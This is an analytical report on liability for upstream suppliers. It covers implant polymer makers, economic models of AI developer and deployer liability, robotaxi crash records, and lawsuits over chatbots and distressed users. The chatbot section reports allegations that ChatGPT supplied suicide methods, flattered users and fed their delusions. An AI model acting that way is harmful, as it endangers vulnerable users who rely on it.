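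## Suppliers whose product others build on: implant materials and AI models

In June 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy while facing many lawsuits. Its implants had been breaking apart, and patients were losing bone around them. Since Vitek could no longer pay, patients sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer for the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but it stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. AI developers could end up in DuPont's position, because many of their customers are deployers (companies that build a product or service on someone else's AI model), and some deployers will be too small to pay for the harm they cause.

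### Five cents of polymer

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that each Vitek implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, from which DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont spent ten years and more than $40 million fighting 651 lawsuits that 1,605 people, patients and their spouses, filed.

Silicone breast implants led to similar suits. When the manufacturer Dow Corning went bankrupt in 1995, plaintiffs were already suing its parent companies and other silicone suppliers.

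For about 30 years, the big suppliers had sold to medical companies while warning them that the device maker had to judge whether a material was safe in the body. The lawsuits ended that practice. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that, because of "unpredictable and excessive costs", it could no longer justify unrestricted sales at normal prices. The letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, gave makers of permanent implants about a year to find another supplier. Makers of temporary implants could keep buying, but only under contracts with special terms for managing the risk.

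In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. The association wanted legal protection for suppliers, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but DuPont's and Dow's actions are consistent with the survey.

### Fewer new implants

To measure the effect on new devices, Galasso and Luo counted the US medical device patents applied for each year from 1985 to 1995. They classified a patent subclass as an implant subclass if at least 80 percent of its patents contained words that indicate an implant. They compared implant subclasses with other device subclasses before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves would have reduced demand for those.

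After 1990 the average implant subclass had about 0.98 patents a year, an estimated 36 percent fewer than the 1.54 it would have had if the earlier gap between implants and other devices had stayed the same. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened through 1995 as more suppliers withdrew. In the preferred estimate, applications to the FDA for the highest-risk implants also fell by about half relative to other high-risk devices.

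Device makers might have cut back because they feared lawsuits themselves, or because patients had lost trust in implants. Galasso and Luo tested this by comparing American companies with foreign ones. Foreign companies selling in the United States faced the same courts and patients, but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. In each subclass, implant patenting fell by 0.34 patents a year more among American companies than among foreign ones. This is good evidence that losing suppliers mattered, though it doesn't rule out some effect from the other causes.

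Galasso and Luo found no fall in patents for the polymers involved, even at DuPont, which suggests that the suppliers' own research didn't suffer. But they estimate that implant makers and patients lost at least $4.1 billion a year. The estimate covers only four types of device and doesn't subtract the injuries that the missing implants might have caused.

Liability doesn't usually have this effect. An earlier study that Galasso and Luo cite found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, and their own earlier work found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that after lawsuits over a device, companies introduced fewer new products in the same category, but other categories weren't affected and patenting didn't slow. The jaw implant suits probably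 did wider damage because they hit companies that supplied makers of all kinds of implants.

### Why a general supplier leaves first

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a short model. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to *θ* other markets of the same size. It expects a liability of *l* on each unit it sells to implant makers, on a scale where no implant maker would pay more than 1 for a unit. The supplier's best price is (1 + *l*)/2, and it sells (1 − *l*)/2 units. A moderate *l* raises the price and reduces sales, as in Shavell's taxi example. Once *l* reaches 1, no price that implant makers would pay leaves a profit, so the supplier stops selling to them.

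Leaving the implant market costs the supplier very little. Without liability, implants would provide 1/(1 + *θ*) of its profit, where *θ* is the number of other markets, or 1 percent if there were 99 of them. The real share was far smaller, since polymer sales for implants were about 0.005 percent of sales to other industries.

Galasso and Luo give several reasons why DuPont didn't raise the price, even though an implant maker would presumably have paid much more than five cents for a material it couldn't replace. Customers could often buy the same polymer from wholesalers, so a higher price for implant makers would have been hard to enforce. Separate contracts with many small customers would have cost more to write than the sales were worth. After Vitek, buyers and sellers would also have struggled to agree on how large the risk was. A supplier could ask an implant maker to cover its legal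 costs, but that promise would be worthless if the implant maker went bankrupt.

A large, wealthy supplier can expect more lawsuits than a small one that sells the same material, because people with weak claims are more likely to sue a company that can pay. Its sales to implant makers are also too small to give it much reason to study how to make implants safer. An implant maker has a much stronger reason to improve them, because it might have no business left if it stopped making them.

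Withdrawal was easier to justify in the Texas oil fields than in implant materials, because many of the oil firms that left earned less than the cost of the damage they could do. DuPont spent $40 million defending itself, mostly in cases where no court found it responsible, so its exit is weak evidence about whether implants were worth their risks.

### A shield for suppliers

Congress responded in August 1998 with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. President Clinton wrote in his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) that suppliers had never been found liable but feared the cost of defending themselves.

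Under the Act, a supplier has to pay for harm from an implant only if it made or sold the implant, or delivered material that didn't meet the contract or the agreed specifications. A judge can dismiss other claims before most of discovery, the expensive stage in which each side must hand over evidence. Patients must normally sue the implant's maker as well.

Negligent suppliers can still have to pay. Within 90 days of a final judgment, the implant maker or the patient can ask the court to bring back a supplier whose negligence helped cause the harm. If the patient asks, the court must also find that she is unlikely to recover her full damages from the remaining defendants. The Act also limits the use of thinly funded subsidiaries. If an implant maker can't pay, the court can hold a supplier under the same ownership liable as though it had made the implant.

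Implant patenting recovered relative to patenting of other devices about four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration, and other causes could have contributed over such a long delay.

A similar shield for AI developers would be harder to justify. DuPont didn't design the jaw joint and probably could have done little to make it safer. An AI developer trains the model that gives the harmful answer and can change its behavior for every deployer at once. The deployer also has some control, since it chooses the task and can add its own training or checks. Two recent theoretical models address how the law should divide the cost of harm between parties that can both improve safety.

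### Liability and access fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that sells access to its AI to several competing companies. The example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies add safety training of their own and then compete for customers.

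At first only the agencies pay for mistakes. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

*c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*,

where *n* is the amount of data the developer uses for safety training, *k* is the amount the agency adds, and *β* determines how quickly mistakes fall with more data. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because the developer's data fit the agency's work less well than its own. More training shrinks the part of the cost that contains *b*, but *a* remains even with perfect training.

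The developer isn't liable, but it still gains from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. It receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. The agencies generally invest more than would be best for the industry, because lower costs help each of them take business from the others.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. Its liability per unit of sales has a fixed part, *a′*, and a part that training can shrink, *b′*. Let *g* be the gap between the most that any customer would pay and what it costs to serve that customer with a perfectly trained model. Before the change, investment in safety depends on the product *g·b*. Afterwards it depends on

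*(g − a′)(b + b′)*.

The new liability increases how much everybody can save through training, which raises *b + b′*. But it also makes the service less profitable, so the agencies sell less and each safety improvement pays off on fewer sales.

For example, suppose *g* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.02, so the product starts at 0.01. If *a′* and *b′* are both 0.01, the product rises to 0.0147. With *β* equal to 1, total safety training rises by about a fifth while the agencies are still adding their own. If instead *a′* is 0.05 and *b′* is 0.001, the product falls to 0.00945 and training falls by about 3 percent.

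The result therefore depends mainly on how much of the liability the parties can avoid through safety work. Tsoy also assumes that the costs training can reduce are small compared with *g*, so new liability lowers investment only if its fixed part is many times larger than the part training can reduce. Legal costs like DuPont's, which arise even when a company has done nothing wrong, could meet that condition, but damages for mistakes that better training would prevent would not.

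In Tsoy's model, a law that only divides an existing liability between the developer and the agencies changes neither safety investment nor profits. The developer raises its fee by the damages it expects to pay, so the agencies pay higher fees but lower damages.

Tsoy's equations describe small, frequent mistakes, not catastrophes. They also assume that all the agencies are alike, so the developer has no unusually risky customer to drop, and dropping such customers was the implant suppliers' main response. Strict rules could still make the AI unprofitable for everybody. A deployer that switched to a freely downloadable model would also lose the benefit of the developer's further safety work, and Tsoy finds that total safety investment would then generally be lower.

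### Who checks the answer

Tsoy's agencies know how much safety work the developer has done before they agree on a fee. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that customers can't see this. In its model, a professional such as a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that pays more but might harm the patient. She asks an AI, which sometimes hallucinates, giving a plausible answer based on false information. She can pay to check the answer, but checking doesn't catch every hallucination.

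Under operator liability, the professional pays for any harm to the patient. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the professional followed the AI's recommendation. In a numerical example from De Chiara and colleagues, the risky treatment is worth 4 to the professional and has a 30 percent chance of causing harm of 20 to the patient. That harm would also cost her 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations.

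Suppose the AI has sound information half the time and otherwise does no better than a coin toss, so that it is right 75 percent of the time. If it recommends the risky treatment, the chance of harm is still 12.5 percent. If the professional is liable, she expects to gain 1.0 by following the recommendation immediately and about 1.9 by checking first, so she checks. If the developer is liable, she expects to gain 3.5 without checking and about 2.4 with checking, so she doesn't check.

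Holding operators liable leads them to check the AI's recommendations only if checks are cheap and effective enough and the AI is neither very poor nor very good. With these numbers, a liable professional checks when the AI is right between about 57 and 95 percent of the time. Below that range, she avoids the risky treatment whatever the AI recommends. Above it, a check costs more than it is worth.

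However, operator liability gives the developer no reason to improve the AI, because the developer doesn't pay for the harm and customers won't pay for improvements they can't see. Developer liability gives it one, but can lead the professional not to check. The table shows what society gains after subtracting the costs of harm, checks and improvements, using the same numbers and the illustration's cost of improving the AI.

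| How often the AI is right before the developer improves it | Net gain if the professional pays | Net gain if the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0 (the developer doesn't sell) |
| 75% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

If the professional pays for the harm, she checks in all three cases and the AI's accuracy doesn't change. If the developer pays, it raises the AI's accuracy from 75 to about 82 percent, or from 90 to about 95 percent, and the professional never checks. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the better rule may change as the technology improves, because a weak AI needs someone to check it, while checking a strong one adds less than the developer could by improving it.

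In the 60 percent case, the developer does what DuPont did. It knows its customers won't check and that it would pay for any resulting harm, so it sets a price nobody will accept. Society loses a small gain that careful professionals could have made with the same AI.

Developer liability doesn't always make professionals reckless. A professional who cares a great deal about her reputation may avoid a mediocre AI because she knows she won't check it. Better checking can also lead the developer to invest less than it should, because the more hallucinations professionals catch, the less it expects to pay.

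The law could combine the rules by making the developer pay only if the professional had checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that this encourages checking, sometimes too much. Once the AI is accurate enough, though, professionals stop checking, so the developer no longer has a reason to improve it. Courts would also need evidence that the professional had checked and, in some cases, of what she had found. Getting this evidence could be expensive, or impossible if she kept no record.

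Some risky choices are worth making even without advice, because the chance of harm is low. De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability always does better than operator liability for these choices, since the professional acts the same way under both and only the developer's incentive changes.

If customers could see how accurate the AI was, operator liability would produce the best result in this economic model, because the developer could charge more for a better product. Tsoy's result that splitting liability changes only the fees relies on the same kind of knowledge. So who pays probably matters most when customers can't judge how safe an AI model is. De Chiara and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers often keep their training data and model designs secret. But large deployers can run their own tests, so they may know more than customers do in the economic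 model.

### Contracts that move the cost

Developers and deployers can also shift these costs between them by contract, for example with an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal losses. In September 2023 Microsoft in effect volunteered for developer liability when it promised to protect paying customers against copyright suits over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and also commit Microsoft to work harder at avoiding infringement, since it would have to pay for the results.

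The promise applied only to customers who used the content filters built into Microsoft's products. This resembles the rule under which a developer pays only if the professional has checked the system's answer, but it is probably much easier to prove that a filter was on than that a doctor thought carefully about an answer.

Copyright infringement is a fairly natural risk for a developer to accept, because the developer chooses the training data and filters, and a customer often can't tell whether an image or code copies someone's work. A developer has less control over a deployer that uses its model to advise patients, and may prefer a contract that leaves the risk of harm to patients with the deployer.

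Implant suppliers that stayed in the market used contracts of that kind. They required implant makers to sign strong indemnities and to prove before a sale that they had the insurance or assets to honor them. Small companies would have found these terms hardest to meet. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting fell less at the six largest device companies than elsewhere, perhaps partly because those companies could give suppliers the guarantees they wanted. If AI developers demanded similar guarantees, they might lose as customers the start-ups least able to pay for harm, including some with useful products.

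An indemnity from the deployer can also undo a law that makes the developer pay. If customers can't tell how safe the AI model is, the developer again has no reason to improve it. This problem is relevant to one model bill's proposed ban on forced indemnities. Customers who know how safe the model is can bargain for a lower fee in return for taking on the risk.

Neither kind of contract binds a stranger whom the AI harms, so she can still sue the developer. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, as Vitek did, its promise to cover the developer's losses will be worth little.

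## Driverless cars whose operator answers for crashes

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the ride service, so it has no customer like Vitek between it and the people its cars might injure, and no driver to share the blame. Its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google, could pay almost any judgment. Few AI companies come so close to being the residual claimant for the harm their systems do, and Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. But Waymo has taken its cars off freeways, General Motors has closed its robotaxi business, and Mercedes has dropped a system whose crashes it had promised to answer for. The threat of damages seems to have played a small part in all three decisions.

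### What a crash costs the operator

If a Waymo car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue Waymo over either careless driving or a defective driving system. Waymo also pays to repair the car, which carries expensive sensors, and loses fares until the car is back on the road. When an ordinary taxi crashes, the driver, the car's owner, the ride-hailing company and their insurers may divide these costs, so none of them gains the full benefit of safer driving.

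Waymo still doesn't pay for every crash. If someone runs into the back of one of its cars, that driver's insurer normally pays, even if a human driving the Waymo would have braked less suddenly. Waymo also pays little for the delays it causes, because people don't sue over five minutes, even if a robotaxi stalled at an intersection delays a hundred of them by that long.

Deaths cost the operator less than they cost society. Damages for a death mostly replace the income and support that survivors have lost, so they can be small if the victim was retired and lived alone. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it evaluates new safety rules.

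Waymo also earns nothing for preventing crashes that a human driver would have had. Suppose a human-driven taxi does 10 cents of crash harm per mile and a robotaxi does 2 cents. If the robotaxi earns only 1 cent a mile before paying for crashes, full liability makes it unprofitable and its operator withdraws it. Harm then rises by 8 cents for every mile that people travel by ordinary taxi instead. This wouldn't happen if human drivers paid for all the harm they did, because taxi fares would be higher and the robotaxi could charge more. But many American drivers carry only the minimum insurance their state requires, often $25,000 or $30,000 per injured person, and have few other assets.

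### The safety record

According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to measure their effect on deaths alone.

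The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger cars in the same counties. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

A more independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, since companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about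 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in the company's own analysis. Both analyses rely on Waymo's count of its miles.

Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data, so someone else probably pays for many of its remaining crashes.

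Insurance claims come closer to measuring what the operator has to pay. Waymo (2024) worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims. Waymo's property damage claims were 88 percent lower and its injury claims 92 percent lower. The reductions were nearly as large when compared with human-driven recent models that had driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts the counts behind these percentages at nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25. Two injury claims is a small sample, and injured people sometimes file long after a crash, but a few late claims would still leave the total well below the human figure.

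These counts give a rough idea of how strong the financial incentive is. If every claim cost $100,000 to settle, a high figure for dented cars, Waymo's 11 claims would have cost about 4 cents a mile and the human drivers' 100 claims about 40 cents. Saving about 35 cents a mile is a real reward for safe driving in a business whose fares are a few dollars a mile. But a company that loses its permit loses the whole fare, so the regulator's threat is larger. No robotaxi company operates without liability, so nobody can measure how much of Waymo's care is due to liability.

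### Easier and harder streets

A driverless-car company can look safer than it is by choosing where its cars drive, much as a surgeon can by turning away hard cases. Suppose drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles in the center and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the center, for an average of 3. Robotaxis that stay in the suburbs and have 1.8 crashes per million miles look 40 percent safer than the average driver, but are only 10 percent safer than drivers on the same streets.

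Waymo's researchers correct for this by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In the invented city, a robotaxi that drove three-quarters of its miles in the center would be compared with a human benchmark of 5 instead of 3. The correction can therefore make a company that drives on hard streets look safer and one that avoids them look less safe.

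IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives results by city. They look quite different from Waymo's.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate of the difference | IIHS estimate for police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
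| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

The Austin result rests on few miles, because Waymo only began operating there in 2024. The gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. Part of it probably comes from counting crashes without injuries, and part from the weighting, which matters most in a city where some streets are much more dangerous than others. Anyone who distrusts the weighting can treat the 90 percent as an upper estimate. Still, Waymo's expansion shows that it was not only looking for easy streets. It opened to the public in Phoenix, where the human benchmark is the lowest in the table, and went next to San Francisco, where it is the highest.

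Researchers can't correct for every difference between Waymo's driving and human driving. Crash rates are higher late at night, but human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day. The averages also wouldn't reveal whether a company stopped its cars in storms while everyone else kept driving. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record can't be used to predict how the cars would perform in a Boston winter.

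Robotaxis also drive empty between rides, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. This seems to explain little of the result, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, whether or not anyone was inside, also fell by 82 percent.

Waymo's analysis excludes freeways for both its own cars and human drivers, but the IIHS analysis may include them for human drivers only. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, although 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the IIHS human figures include freeways, the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, since freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. For example, if freeways carried 40 percent of human driving, the human crash rate on other roads would be 1.3 times the average, and Waymo's advantage would be about 75 percent instead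 of 68.

An insurer has to guess how a car will do in a city where it has never driven. When data are thin, insurers usually take a weighted average of a city's own crash rate and the overall rate, giving the city's own rate more weight as its mileage grows. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Even with that much data, each city's own record received a weight of only 12 to 46 percent. Each software update also changes the risk, which makes past crash rates a poor guide to future ones. Premiums for robotaxis in new cities will therefore follow the actual risk only loosely and give operators less reason to take care. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, could bear the losses itself, but a start-up would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's guess.

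### Waymo leaves the freeways

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the cars' repeated entry into construction zones, which earlier corrections had not stopped.

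Liability can't explain the ban. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction closure, so it probably owed no damages. The regulator acted because of the danger to road workers, before anyone had a claim.

The company's own decision is harder to explain. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force. It may have feared a lawsuit over a road worker's death, similar orders from other states, or more videos like the widely shared one from Interstate 280. Any of these fears would explain the pause, and Waymo has said only that it is evaluating its performance.

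This looks more like a pause to improve safety than a permanent withdrawal, since Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But it had already stopped freeway rides in May, when it recalled its cars over the same problem. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed service later in the year, and the incursions in November suggest that the first fixes weren't enough.

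The ban makes road workers safer, but it isn't clear that it makes travel safer overall. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers' crash rate there. Riders who would have taken the freeway now go by city streets, which usually have more crashes per mile, or ride with a human driver. Waymo's 82 percent figure won't reflect any of these effects because it covers only surface streets.

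### Cruise and the cost of a single crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was Waymo's main American rival in 2023. On October 2 of that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide.

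News reports put Cruise's settlement with the woman at between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise also paid about $2 million in federal penalties because its crash reports had left out the dragging. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company, so the settlement and penalties came to roughly a thousandth of that sum. Losing its permit and the public's trust cost Cruise far more. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, saying that expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

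The omission also shows a weakness of making companies pay for harm. Paying for crashes gives a company a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to hide what happened when they occur. The same incentive can distort safety statistics that depend on companies' own reports.

Cruise's exit probably did riders little harm. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Riders there could switch to the safer company, much as Texas oil leases went to more careful operators. Riders in other cities mostly went back to human drivers. Such comparisons are rare because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage.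 IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise but could not calculate a rate without mileage.

### Mercedes and the traffic jam

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. The system let the driver look away from the road and watch a film, and Mercedes said it would take responsibility if the system caused a crash while in control. The driver had to be ready to take over within about ten seconds. In the United States it worked only on certain freeways, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 40 miles an hour behind another car, which in practice meant in traffic jams.

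Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, its flagship sedan, introduced in January 2026. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that demand had been weak and the system expensive to build. Mercedes now promotes a system that also works on city streets, but the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. The company has not ruled out a return to hands-off driving with a more capable version.

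No large claim over Drive Pilot seems to have become public, so damages probably didn't end it. Until 2023 an international rule capped such systems at 60 kilometers an hour, which partly explains why its use was so limited. The most direct explanation for its end is cost and demand, since American customers paid about $2,500 a year for a system they could use only in slow traffic on sunny days.

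Responsibility may still have mattered indirectly. A carmaker that answers for crashes has a reason to allow the system only where it is almost sure to work, and each condition it adds makes the system less useful to buyers. Liability may therefore have led to a system restricted so cautiously that too few people wanted it.

The replacement leaves more of the risk with the driver. IIHS warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, which lets drivers' attention drift, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A driver whose attention lapses for these reasons will usually be the one at fault.

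## Chatbots and users in distress

Lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly concern harm to the users themselves, some of whom are lonely, delusional or suicidal, whereas most people a robotaxi might injure are strangers on the road. Such users, like the patients whom hospitals had a reason to avoid under bundled payments, are more likely to be harmed and have more to gain from good help.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. A company that has to pay for harm from such conversations can train its chatbot to handle them better or stop it from having them.

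### What the families allege

Character.AI's app let people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide, and she alleged that his long, intimate conversations with the app's characters caused his death (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

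The defendants argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She also treated the app as a product, as strict product liability requires, but only where the harm came from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Under this test, a missing age check would count as a defect, but a cruel reply from a character might not. Google and the founders also had to stay in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families in these suits.

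No jury heard the case. In January 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several suits over harm to teenagers. The terms are confidential, and the companies admitted nothing. *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) describes the remaining suits as unproven.

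Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him away from people who might have helped (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and did so when users asked for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). If that is true, it helps the family under negligence as well as strict liability, because OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a precaution it already uses elsewhere is unreasonable.

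OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. If OpenAI is right about the referrals, how often a chatbot mentions a crisis line is a poor measure of care.

The family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards in May 2024, when it replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to stay in the conversation and encourage the user to get help. The newer instruction is closer to how crisis counselors work, since they try to keep a caller talking. A jury could still find that ChatGPT handled these conversations too poorly for OpenAI to allow them. But if juries generally treat dropping a refusal policy as evidence of fault, refusing will be the legally safest policy for every company, whether or not it helps users.

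In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in one day, for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. A San Francisco court combined twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July a California man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had pushed him deeper into delusions he had described to it (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

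Not every plaintiff or victim was recognizably at risk. One of three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon with no history of mental illness, who died after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter that looked for despair or a psychiatric diagnosis would probably have missed him. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, who had taken no part in the conversations, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit merely because a similar one was pending in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked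 murder-suicide*).

None of these cases seems to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so courts haven't settled how to prove that a chatbot caused a death. In some states, it may be even harder to recover damages for psychological injury without physical harm. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, a federal court in New York dismissed claims over addiction to an online platform because the state's product liability law requires physical injury.

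### Paying for harm without fault

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would require chatbot providers to ensure that use of their chatbots does not injure users, and would hold them liable even if they had taken all reasonable care in design and distribution. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill covers general-purpose and customer service chatbots as well as companions, and applies to businesses that make chatbots available as well as to developers. The bill passed its first committee by five votes to one, with one abstention, and is now before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

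The bill follows a model written by three advocacy groups. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) declares chatbots to be products and sets liability rules. According to Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), the model also requires designs that guard against compulsive use, suicidality and emotional dependence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, a similar bill, contains the same duty to prevent injury.

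How strict these bills are depends on how courts interpret the word "product". American courts have long held makers liable for defective products even if they were careful, but the injured person still has to show a defect. If judges read that requirement into A5607, a company with a well-designed chatbot could win; otherwise it would pay for every injury its chatbot caused.

In the second case, strict liability could lead to the wrong result for distressed users. Suppose 100,000 of them each pay 200 dollars a year, or 20 million in total. Even with every worthwhile precaution, the chatbot contributes to 5 deaths a year, but it also prevents 12. If the company must pay 5 million dollars for each death the chatbot contributes to, it owes 25 million a year, so it stops serving these users and 7 more people die each year. If the chatbot prevented only 2 deaths a year, withdrawing would save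 3 lives. The company makes the same choice either way, because nobody pays it for the deaths it prevents. Many real users pay nothing, so their revenue would cover even less.

Courts would also struggle with causation. If 50 million Americans use a chatbot, about 7,000 of them would die by suicide each year at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000, even if the chatbot had no effect. No study supports a cutoff for chatbots like the ten-week rule for swine flu claims. Lawyers do have the conversations, which are better evidence than any vaccine record, but a disturbing transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

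NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that AI systems aren't products and that negligence and fraud laws already hold bad actors responsible. But injured users suing for negligence would face the same problem of proof as in Shavell's crane example. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain kinds of harm, but companies that made reasonable efforts would have a defense.

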